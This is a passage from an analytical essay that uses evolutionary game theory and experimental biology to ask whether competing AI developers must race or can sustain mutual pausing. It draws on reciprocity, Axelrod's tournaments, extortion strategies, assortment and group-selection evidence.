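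The reason is that one equilibrium is easier to leave by accident than the other. Suppose there are twenty developers and the chance of doom is 20 per cent, which puts the tipping point at 44 per cent. In each round every developer makes the best reply to the current mix, except that 5 per cent of the time it does the opposite by mistake. If all are building, at least nine have to pause by mistake in the same round before pausing becomes the best reply, which happens about once in 5 million rounds. If all are pausing, at least twelve have to build by mistake in the same round before building becomes the best reply, which happens about once in 47 billion rounds. Over a long enough period, the group therefore spends more than 99.9 per cent of its time pausing.

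But a group that begins by racing takes 5 million rounds on average to stop, so over any realistic period the starting point matters more than risk dominance. The calculation assumes that developers make mistakes independently. The wait would be much shorter if they changed their minds together, for example after an accident that frightened all of them.

None of these papers applies its results to AI. The table below is a new calculation that puts the doom model's payoffs into the papers' conditions for a large population.

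| Chance of doom (p) | Tipping point | Lone newcomer that selection favours | Long-run outcome if mistakes are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | None | Builder | Building |
| 10% to 14.3% | 100% to 67% | Builder | Building |
| 14.3% to 18.2% | 67% to 50% | Neither | Building |
| 18.2% to 25% | 50% to 33% | Neither | Pausing |
| Above 25% | Below 33% | Pauser | Pausing |

Pausing becomes an equilibrium at 10 per cent and risk-dominant at 18.2 per cent, but selection favours a takeover by a lone pauser only above 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, an industry in which everyone pauses is stable and will probably survive a single defector, but a single developer that pauses in the middle of a race will probably not lead others to pause. People who disagree about whether a race is inevitable may have different thresholds in mind.

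### A handful of firms

The Anh Han (2023) notes in *Evolutionary game theory: the mathematics of evolution and collective behaviours* that populations too small for the replicator equation need methods that allow for chance. Even the AI race model Han describes has 100 development teams, far more than the real race.

Small numbers make it harder for a lone pauser to spread. For a population of any size under weak selection, the condition that Nowak and colleagues derived is

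R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4)

With the payoffs of the doom model, this reduces to p > N/(4N − 6). The threshold is 25.4 per cent for 100 developers, 29 per cent for ten, 36 per cent for five and 50 per cent for three. With two developers, no chance of doom below 100 per cent is enough.

Nowak and colleagues explain that helping a competitor in a very small population puts the helper at a significant disadvantage. When one of two developers pauses and the other builds, the pauser gets S and the builder gets T, which is always higher. Even if the chance of doom were 90 per cent, the builder would expect −8 and the pauser −8.2, so a process that copies whoever is ahead would still spread building. This result applies to rivals who care only about relative position. A government that cares about its own prospects would compare the −8 it gets by building alone with the 0 it gets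 if both pause.

A more serious problem with applying these thresholds to AI is that they use expected payoffs, which include a disaster that may never have happened. Companies copy the results they can see, and investors reward those results. Until a disaster occurs, a lone builder keeps whatever it has won, while a pauser has no visible gain from its caution. To anyone who copies success, the game looks as if p were zero, and building is then the better move whatever others do. A disaster that destroyed everyone would not help the pausers, since it would destroy them too. The case for inevitability is therefore stronger in this evolutionary form than the table suggests. Selection can favour caution if careless developers suffer smaller accidents of their own, or if customers and regulators penalise them for the risks they take. Otherwise, somebody has to act on a danger before it affects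 anyone's results.

In other respects, small numbers make the outcome less certain. With five developers, the neutral benchmark is 20 per cent, so luck can easily override a modest advantage. If one chief executive switches strategy, the share of cooperators changes by 20 percentage points. Companies also don't behave much like the individuals in the model, where each newcomer copies one existing member exactly and replaces another. Companies merge, split and hire each other's staff, and new ones enter the market. The mathematics can show which conditions help cooperators, but its exact percentages do not reliably predict what five companies will do.

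### How repeatable evolution has proved

Biologists have measured how much the outcome of evolution depends on history and luck. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same clone, in separate flasks under identical conditions. Every day researchers transfer 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold. Every 500 generations they also freeze a sample. The frozen bacteria remain alive, so researchers can restart a population from any of these samples.

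The twelve populations evolved in many of the same ways, according to Blount (2011), *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*. All of them became much fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly. They all evolved larger cells, grew faster on glucose and lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. At least three genes mutated in every population, although most genes had no mutations in any of them.

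Citrate use is the major exception. The medium contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat citrate when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved the ability, although each had produced billions of mutations. In January 2003, one flask turned unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, threw the culture away and restarted the population from a frozen sample. Within three weeks the new culture turned cloudy too, and tests showed that the population's own bacteria were eating the citrate.

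The citrate users nearly failed to establish themselves. They made up about 0.5 per cent of the population at generation 31,500 and 19 per cent at generation 32,500, but only 1.1 per cent at generation 33,000. Blount and his co-authors think that the other bacteria had acquired a mutation that helped them compete for glucose. Soon afterwards an improved form of the citrate user multiplied, and the population grew several times larger.

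The ability might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by restarting the population from many points in its past. If only one rare mutation mattered, the starting point should have made no difference.

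| Replay experiment | Replays | New citrate users | Probability of so strong a pattern if the starting point made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in flasks for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 0.0085 |
| Growth on citrate plates for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 0.0007 |
| Growth on citrate plates for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 0.08 |

All 17 new citrate users came from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. The largest experiment is weak evidence by itself, but when the experiments are combined, the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance is below 0.0001. Some change by generation 20,000 had made citrate use possible later. Citrate use was still unlikely to evolve, since fewer than 1 per cent of the 2,360 replays started from that generation or later produced a citrate user.

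*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviewed 51 laboratory studies and found a similar mixture. Populations that start out the same usually improve in similar ways, but they differ more in their physical traits and more still in their genes. Repetition is common among close relatives and becomes less common as their histories diverge.

Other biologists put more weight on repetition. Simon Conway Morris holds that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". In support, *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) cites the rotating motor that drives bacterial flagella, which evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Sometimes history affects only when a trait appears. Blount describes two features of cheilostome bryozoans, a group of colonial sea animals, that appeared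 22 and 33 million years after the spines from which they developed, and then evolved several times independently. Even the citrate result depends on the strength of selection. Blount and colleagues report that another team obtained new citrate users by applying prolonged and intense selection for that ability.

These experiments test whether evolution repeats itself, not whether racers win, since bacteria in a flask don't decide whether to cooperate. But they suggest that changes tend to appear everywhere if they bring an immediate benefit and any population can reach them. Changes that need several steps, some with no immediate benefit, depend much more on history. Cutting a safety test to release a product sooner resembles the first kind of change. An expensive safety practice that benefits a company only after most rivals have adopted it is closer to the second. If the comparison holds,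 pressure to race should appear in almost any competitive industry, while the means of resisting it may appear in only a few.

Strong competition can prevent an innovation. According to work that Blount and colleagues describe, citrate use slightly benefited the original bacteria, but early mutants could not compete with rivals that were rapidly improving on glucose. For a time the ability even became harmful. Weak citrate users could survive long enough to get better only after the rapid improvement on glucose had slowed. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the innovation depended on keeping the potential for it until competition subsided.

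The citrate users did not eliminate the other bacteria either. Bacteria that could not use citrate remained better at competing for glucose, and when Blount mixed the two types in different proportions, the glucose specialists always moved towards about 1 per cent of the population. This resembles the hawk–dove game, in which the rarer type has the advantage. A developer with a specialised market might survive in the same way, though at 1 per cent it would have little influence on how other developers behaved.

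In another of Lenski's twelve populations, the lineage that eventually won was at first less fit than a competitor that later died out. When researchers replayed the contest from early samples, the same lineage tended to win again because it was more likely to produce large beneficial mutations. A developer whose safety work makes later progress easier could catch up in the same way, if it stayed in business long enough to benefit.

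## When repeated dealings sustain cooperation

The theorem that defectors displace cooperators assumes that players meet once and know nothing of each other's past. But governments and AI companies deal with the same few rivals repeatedly. Players who expect to meet again can base their choices on how the other has behaved. Game theorists call this reciprocity, and it can leave a defector worse off later.

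Whether that cost is large enough depends on how likely another round is. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, and suppose that each round has a probability δ of leading to another. The other player follows a strategy known as grim: it cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for ever. Against grim, a player can

- cooperate in every round, for an expected total of R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ); or
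- defect from now on, for T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, so the chance of another round must be at least one half. That chance must be higher if a player cares less about later rounds.

Tit for tat is a milder strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. A player can therefore defect once, cooperate in the next round while tit for tat retaliates, and return to mutual cooperation in the third. Those first two rounds earn the player 5 and then 0, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 3 and 3. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ has to be at least (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. Tit for tat needs a higher δ to deter defection because its punishment is lighter.

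Above the threshold, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If δ is 3/4, a game lasts four rounds on average, and the expected totals are as follows.

| | The other plays grim | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim** | 12 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 8 | 4 |

A player who thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance of facing grim does better to play grim too. That threshold rises to 50 per cent if δ is 0.6 and falls to 6 per cent if δ is 0.9. But two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, however long the game goes on.

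The folk theorem shows how wide the range of equilibria is. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure alone. In this game a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting. Suppose one player cooperates in every round and the other only in every second round. The first averages 1.5 per round and the second averages 4. The exploited player may accept this if the alternative is permanent mutual defection. The folk theorem therefore refutes the claim that racing must be the only equilibrium between rivals who keep meeting, but it does not predict that they will cooperate, or share the gains fairly if they do.

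### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the tournament reported in Axelrod (1980), *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, to find out which strategies do well in practice. He invited people, mostly experts in game theory, to submit computer programs. Each of the 14 entries played a long repeated game against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, had the highest average score.

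Axelrod then published the results and invited people to beat tit for tat. The second tournament, reported in Axelrod (1980), *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, drew 62 entrants, including readers of computer hobbyist magazines. This time the players did not know how long each game would last. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again.

Tit for tat cannot outscore its partner in any single game, because it defects only after its partner has. It won on total points because it never defected first, retaliated at once and cooperated again once its partner did. More aggressive programs did well against weak ones but fell into long exchanges of defections with each other.

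The lesson holds up less well in other conditions. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs to run on modern computers and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31 per cent. The programs also cooperated unusually often, 75 per cent of the time on average, partly because many entrants knew how tit for tat had done and designed their programs to work well with it.

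When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, tit for tat fell out of the top ten. In another of their contests, with 272 strategies and no such errors, the best of the original entries came sixteenth. Most of the leading strategies had been evolved or trained by computer, and they cooperated with each other while exploiting weaker opponents. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that does well in all settings.

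### Mistakes and slow invasions

Errors hurt tit for tat because it punishes accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may end the feud or lock them into mutual defection. Over a long game with rare errors, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose every move by tossing a coin.

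One remedy is to forgive some defections at random, but only up to a limit. A player who defects once gains 2 immediately, then loses 3 if the partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability f, the expected loss is 3(1 − f), which is at least as large as the gain only if f is at most one third. In a long game, a generous tit for tat that forgives up to a third of defections can therefore recover from accidental defections without rewarding deliberate ones.

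Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect once and then both return to cooperation. But against someone who always defects, this strategy cooperates every other round. With Axelrod's payoffs, the defector then alternates between 5 and 1, averaging the same 3 points it would earn from mutual cooperation, so the strategy does little to deter deliberate defection.

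Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that, even without mistakes, no pure strategy (one that does not randomise) is evolutionarily stable if future rounds are likely enough. Other strategies can therefore displace even a cooperative one. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a newcomer that retaliates only after two defections in a row earns the same as the residents, because nobody defects. If a few suspicious players join, opening with a defection and then copying their partner's previous move, tit for tat and these players take turns defecting indefinitely. The newcomer ignores the opening defection, so it and the suspicious players cooperate from then on. It now earns more than tit for tat and spreads. Boyd later showed that occasional mistakes can make some strategies stable, because they expose differences between strategies that would otherwise stay hidden.

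Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen extended the argument to what they call indirect invasions, in which a harmless strategy drifts into the population and makes it possible for another to invade. They proved that every strategy is vulnerable to such invasions when the future matters enough. The payoffs above, with δ at 3/4, show how this can happen in both directions.

Suppose everyone plays tit for tat and earns 12 per game. Players who cooperate unconditionally also earn 12, so their numbers can grow by chance. A permanent defector would earn 8 against tit for tat but 20 against an unconditional cooperator. Once more than a third of the population cooperates unconditionally, defectors earn more than 12 on average and start to spread. If few tit-for-tat players are left by then, cooperation collapses.

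In a population of permanent defectors, everyone earns 4. Suspicious players, who defect first and then copy the other player's last move, also earn 4 there, so they too can multiply by chance. A tit-for-tat newcomer earns 3 against a permanent defector but about 8.6 against a suspicious player, so tit-for-tat begins to spread once suspicious players exceed 18 per cent of the population. In García and van Veelen's simulations, cooperation repeatedly rises and collapses in this way, with no change in the payoffs.

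How much time a population spends cooperating or defecting depends on the conditions. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that simulated evolution could settle on either one. Changing the mutation rate, how quickly players were replaced or how much they remembered could switch the outcome.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that let one player in a repeated game dictate how the two players share the gains. For the previous thirty years, most researchers had assumed that neither player could do this. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the original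 proof.

They depend on a simple fact about long games. A player can't keep switching from defection to cooperation without also switching back, so its average change of behaviour is zero. Let c be its chance of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if it cooperated in this one. Let x be its payoff in this round and y the other player's. Suppose that it picks its chances of cooperating so that, after every possible result,

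c = [(x − 1) − 3(y − 1)]/26

Since c averages zero over a long game, so does the right-hand side. The player's average payoff above 1 must therefore be three times the other's, whatever the other does. (The number 26 only keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.)

| Last round | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −13 | 50% |
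| Only the other cooperated | 7 | 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0% |

If the victim refuses to cooperate, both players earn 1 point. Each point the victim gains above that gives the extortioner three, but the victim still gets its highest score by always cooperating. It then averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73.

Extortion does badly once it becomes common. When two extortioners meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, so both must be zero. They earn 1 each, like two permanent defectors. An unconditional cooperator among them earns 1.91, so unconditional cooperation spreads. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), showed that such strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. The paper found an exception when players can recognise others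 using the same strategy, because they can then cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else.

Zero-determinant strategies can also be generous. A generous player measures both players' payoffs against R, which is 3, instead of P, and accepts a shortfall that is, say, twice the other player's. It never outscores the other player in a match, but two generous players earn 3 each. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that in all but the smallest populations, generous strategies resist replacement by other strategies and can displace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy.

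The exception for small populations weakens the hope that generosity will spread among a handful of AI developers. Extortion may also suit rivals who do not copy each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does considerably better when the two players come from separate populations, because an extortioner then never meets another. Two states with different institutions might be such a case. Xu, Zhou and colleagues paired people with computer players for long laboratory games in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), and the extortionate program outscored the generous one. A stubborn player can profit from a partner who adapts, although a population of stubborn players would do very badly.

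### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can control the chance of another round by having a computer randomly continue or end the game. In the best-known such study, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with partners randomly reassigned for every game. T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. The reward for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round differed between groups. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the first round of a game, and how sure a player had to be that their partner was playing grim for grim to be the better choice.

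| Chance of another round | R | Confidence required | Cooperated in first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | None is enough | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% |

In the top row, where defection is the only equilibrium, players learned to defect, and cooperation fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to about 6 per cent in later ones. It also fell, from 31 to 22 per cent, in the two groups where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium but required more than 50 per cent confidence. Where cooperation was risk-dominant, it rose from 47 to 71 per cent, though not in every session.

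Dal Bó and Fréchette found similar results in their survey, which pools 15 papers with 2,415 subjects and over 157,000 choices. The effect of repetition depends heavily on experience. With moderate payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent increases estimated cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. Early researchers, whose subjects played only once, had concluded that repetition hardly mattered.

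Luck also affects how people play later games. People were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. They were also more likely to cooperate after a game that had run long by chance. If a group starts near the tipping point, a few such experiences could move it toward cooperation or away from it.

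Most people used simple strategies. Permanent defection, grim and tit for tat together accounted for most play in 15 of 17 treatments, while win-stay, lose-shift was rare. The survey found no reliable link between cooperation and altruism, patience or personality when cooperation could be an equilibrium. People seem to have cooperated mainly because it benefited them in the long run. That is encouraging for rivals who don't like each other, but such cooperation lasts only while they expect to keep dealing with each other.

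### Where a race breaks the conditions

If both players know which round is the last, each does best to defect then, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in the second-last round therefore can't protect any later cooperation, so each does best to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people do not reason all the way back, as Flood and Dresher had already seen. But the survey reports that in games of known length, cooperation in the last round always drops close to zero. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó) compared games with random and fixed endings of the same expected length, and found that people cooperated more when the ending was random.

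Nobody knows which round of an AI race would be decisive, and this uncertainty helps cooperation. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, δ is 0.95, above the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3. If developers come to believe the chance is 60 per cent, δ falls to 0.4 and neither grim nor tit for tat can deter a defector. A forecast that superintelligence is a year away can therefore weaken cooperation even if it changes nothing else.

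A decisive prize can also remove the punishment for defecting, because a beaten rival may be unable to retaliate. If δ is 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 points in total and defecting against grim is worth 14. If defecting also brings a chance to end the game in the current round and collect a further 100 points in place of all later payoffs, an 18 per cent chance is enough to make defection better. The prize is worth less to players who fear losing control of the technology.

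Reciprocity also requires each side to see what the other does. If a player notices a defection only after four rounds, the threshold for grim rises from 50 to 84 per cent. Evidence on noisy information is mixed. In one experiment that the survey describes, the computer reversed one move in eight, but people cooperated about as much as they would have with perfect information, and became more lenient and forgiving. In another, partners saw only whether a joint project had succeeded. Many cooperated at first, but far fewer pairs were still cooperating by the end. A secret training run may be harder to deal with than either kind of noise, since it might produce no signal until it is finished.

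Defenders of cooperation can reply that rivals meet in many smaller rounds before any decisive one. AI companies release new models several times a year, and governments repeatedly negotiate over chips, exports and standards. Defecting in one of these rounds gains little, and the other side can still respond, so reciprocity has a fair chance of working. Anh Han's model of the AI race includes developers who reciprocate in this way, following safe practices only while their rival does. A good record could also make each side confident enough in the other to cooperate in a stag hunt.

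This reply is right about the early rounds but weaker about the last, because a rival that plans to defect when the prize is large has good reason to behave well while it is small. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what it will do at the end. If both sides expect defection in the last round, their cooperation may start to fail before then. The early rounds are more useful if the rivals use them to change the later game, for instance by learning to inspect each other's work while being cheated would still do them little harm.

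## How groups and networks protect cooperators

Reciprocity protects cooperators who can remember how a partner behaved. Cooperators can also survive without memory if they mostly meet each other, which biologists call assortment. They then receive most of the benefits of cooperation, and defectors find few cooperators to exploit. Kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection, three of Nowak's five mechanisms, all depend on assortment.

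Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, describe two ways that cooperators can come to interact more often with each other. Offspring may settle near their parents, so that neighbours tend to be alike, which can happen even in bacteria. Individuals may also judge a possible partner before deciding whether to deal with it, and this matters more for companies.

### Hamilton's rule

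Suppose that a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, while a defector gives nothing. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2 is a game of this kind, with b = 2, c = 1 and 2 points added to every result. Let x be the share of cooperators in the population, and let r measure assortment, so that

- a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x; and
- a defector's partner cooperates with probability (1 − r)x.

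The gap between the two probabilities is r. Cooperators therefore receive rb more than defectors on average and pay c, so they spread if

rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. Hamilton's r was genetic relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A gene that makes animals help their full siblings can therefore spread if the sibling gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. But the derivation also holds for unrelated cooperators who find each other by other means.

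When players meet at random, r is zero and cooperators always lose, as the displacement theorem implies. If r is 0.6 in the game above, cooperators who make up a tenth of the population earn 2.28 on average and defectors earn 2.08. The rule does not depend on the share of cooperators, so with enough assortment they can spread even when rare, without first reaching a tipping point.

Viruses provide a good test because an experimenter can control how much they mix. Paul Turner and Lin Chao grew populations of phi-6, a virus that infects bacteria. In some populations, viruses were so scarce that each bacterium usually held the descendants of only one. In others, several viruses infected each cell. Viruses in the same cell share a pool of proteins, so a virus can cheat by making less than its share and taking more. The crowded populations evolved for 250 generations, according to *Reduced fecundity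 is the cost of cheating in RNA virus ϕ6*. Turner and Chao then compared a virus from one of them with its ancestor, whose fitness among its own kind they set at 1.

| | Among ancestral viruses | Among evolved viruses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestral virus** | 1 | 0.65 |
| **Evolved virus** | 1.99 | 0.83 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The evolved virus does better than its ancestor whether it is surrounded by ancestral or evolved viruses, so it takes over, and the population ends up 17 per cent less fit than its ancestors. The populations with little mixing did not decline. If these figures held for viruses meeting in pairs, a few cooperators could start to spread among cheats once r passed 0.51, but they could keep cheats out only if r was above 0.85. The thresholds differ because a virus gains much more by cheating against a cooperator (0.99) than against another cheat (0.18).

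### Neighbours on a network

A fixed network can produce assortment among players who have no relatives and recognise nobody. In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, modelled players who each have k neighbours. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. At each step a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with a copy of themselves, with the fitter ones more likely to succeed. Selection then favours a takeover by a lone cooperator if

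b/c > k

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same gap. Copies settle next to the players they come from, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, not counting the gap. That extra neighbour gives it b. The cooperator gives up c for each of its k neighbours, so it does better than the defector if b is larger than ck. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with 1/k in place of r. Players with fewer neighbours depend more on each of them.

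The rule holds for weak selection and for populations much larger than k. It is exact in the limit for a ring and approximate for other networks. Whether it holds also depends on how strategies spread.

| How strategies spread | When selection favours cooperation |
|---|---|
| A random player dies and its neighbours compete for the gap | b/c > k |
| A random player keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour, depending on their success | b/c > k + 2 |
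| A successful player reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never |

Cooperation fails in the last case because the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The defector receives a benefit from the cooperator, which cancels the cooperator's advantage of having one extra cooperating neighbour.

These conditions are hard to meet. If each company watches four others and imitates success, the benefit of cooperation must be more than six times its cost. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the benefit is only twice the cost, which is not enough even on a ring where everyone has two neighbours. If everyone neighbours everyone else, selection opposes cooperators whatever b and c are.

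### When clustering backfires

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that networks can also harm cooperators in the snowdrift game. Taylor and Day explain this game with two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Getting home is worth 4 to each driver, and clearing the road costs 2. If both shovel, they share the cost and get 3 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. Each does best to do the opposite of the other, as in the hawk–dove game, and a population that mixes at random settles at two thirds cooperators. If heavier snow raises the cost of clearing the road to 5, a lone shoveller gets −1 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

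Hauert and Doebeli simulated both games on a grid. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators formed compact clusters whose edges shielded those inside. In the snowdrift game, the clusters grew thin branches because players do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours. This left most cooperators exposed to exploitation. Cooperators became rarer than under random mixing, and when shovelling took enough effort, they died out. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, reports the same contrast on square, triangular and hexagonal grids. In later simulations, spatial structure sometimes helped cooperators in the snowdrift game too, depending on how players changed strategy, but it often hurt them.

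Yeast cells also face a snowdrift game. To live on table sugar, a yeast cell has to release an enzyme that breaks the sugar into simpler ones. *Games microbes play* reports that about 99 per cent of these simpler sugars drift away before the cell can absorb them. A strain that does not make the enzyme can therefore invade a population that does. But under a wide range of conditions the enzyme makers can also invade a population of cheats, and in well-stirred cultures the two coexist, as Gore and his co-authors described in 2009. Contrary to Hauert and Doebeli's theory, spatial structure always helped the cooperating yeast. Their simulations show that clustering can harm cooperators, but they don't reliably predict when it will.

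### Selection between groups

Cooperators can become a smaller share of every group but a larger share of the total population. This can happen with two groups of 100, for example, if the group with more cooperators grows faster.

| | Size before | Cooperators before | Size after | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 | 80 (80%) | 200 | 156 (78%) |
| Second group | 100 | 20 (20%) | 110 | about 20 (18%) |
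| Both together | 200 | 100 (50%) | 310 | about 176 (57%) |

Defectors outgrow cooperators in both groups, but most cooperators live in the group that doubles.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Before the groups grow, the average cooperator lives in a group with 68 per cent cooperators and the average defector in one with 32 per cent. The difference, 0.36, is r. Cooperating reduces an individual's growth factor by 0.25 in the first group and 0.14 in the second, so the average cost is about 0.19. The benefit, b, is the gain from living among only cooperators instead of only defectors, and the value that fits these figures is about 1.69. Then rb is 0.61, well above the cost.

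The gain does not last if the groups stay apart. Suppose each group's growth still depends on its share of cooperators in the same way, and defectors keep the same proportional advantage within each group. Cooperators then peak at about two thirds of the total after four generations, fall below half by the twelfth and reach about a quarter by the twentieth. By the fourth generation, more than nine tenths of all individuals live in the first group, so cooperators and defectors live among a similar mix of individuals. By then r has dropped to about 0.11, and the disadvantage of cooperating outweighs the benefit.

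The gain lasts only if members disperse and form new groups that again differ in their share of cooperators. Dividing everyone at random into two large groups would not work, because both would contain about 57 per cent cooperators. Small groups differ more by chance, but the differences are much larger when relatives stay together or cooperators choose each other.

The biologist Paul Rainey's work on bacterial mats illustrates what happens to a successful group that cannot do this. In an unshaken tube of broth, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* soon uses up the oxygen except near the surface, where mutants that produce a sticky polymer form a mat. Making the polymer lowers their fitness, which was 0.80 relative to 1 for the ancestral type in the first 24 hours, while resources were abundant. The mutants still spread, because their daughter cells stuck together and shared the surface with their own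 kin.

In tubes that began with only mat builders, cells that made no polymer, or defectors, had evolved within the mats by the fifth day. In another test that began with both types, defectors made up 24 per cent of the cells in the mat after three days. That mat gave way under 79 milligrams of glass beads, while a mat of builders alone held 432 milligrams. The mats with defectors collapsed abruptly after the fourth day.

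*Evolution of multicellularity*, an account from Rainey's laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes the mats as an evolutionary dead end because they cannot produce offspring mats. Pieces that break off sink and die. Yet defectors can leave the mat, and some of their descendants mutate back into builders. Rainey therefore suggests treating the defectors as a mat's seeds. In a pond with many reeds, each supporting one mat, a mat whose defectors founded more new mats would spread at the expense of others. Defection, which destroys a single mat, could then help a population of mats evolve, but only if there are many reeds and the collapse of one mat leaves the others intact.

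### The hens and the dispute over group selection

The best-known animal experiment used artificial selection. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected whole families for breeding. Yearly deaths fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, close to the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens housed alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the increase came from better survival, since the daily rate of laying rose only from 52 to 68 per cent.

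The comparison line in the 1996 experiment was unselected. Popular accounts often add a second line of hens, bred from the best layer in each cage, that became killers. Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) introduces an interview with Muir this way, though Muir explains in the interview that breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg. There is better evidence for the story's moral. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a direct comparison in which selecting individual hens made survival worse.

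Muir's cages held families, so both sides of an old dispute over group selection can cite his results. Early group selectionists explained much animal behaviour as being for the good of the group. According to Occam's Typewriter's *Kin are a Group* (2009), biologists dropped this idea in the late 1960s, when they realised that a bullying hen would still dominate a group whose members acted for its good. George Williams, one of the main critics, accepted in 1966 that only selection between groups could produce adaptations for the group's benefit, but argued that it was always too weak to matter. In the 1970s David Sloan Wilson worked out conditions in which it could be strong enough. He and the entomologist E. O. Wilson later summed up the theory: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups."

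Kin-selection theorists have two main objections to group selection. One is that it adds nothing to Hamilton's rule, since it works only to the extent that cooperators' benefits go to other cooperators. The two-group example supports this, as both methods give the same result, but the group version makes it easier to see why dispersal matters. The other objection is empirical. Muir and colleagues explain that group selection works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange members and die out completely when they fail. Most biologists think this combination is too rare in nature to explain much cooperation.

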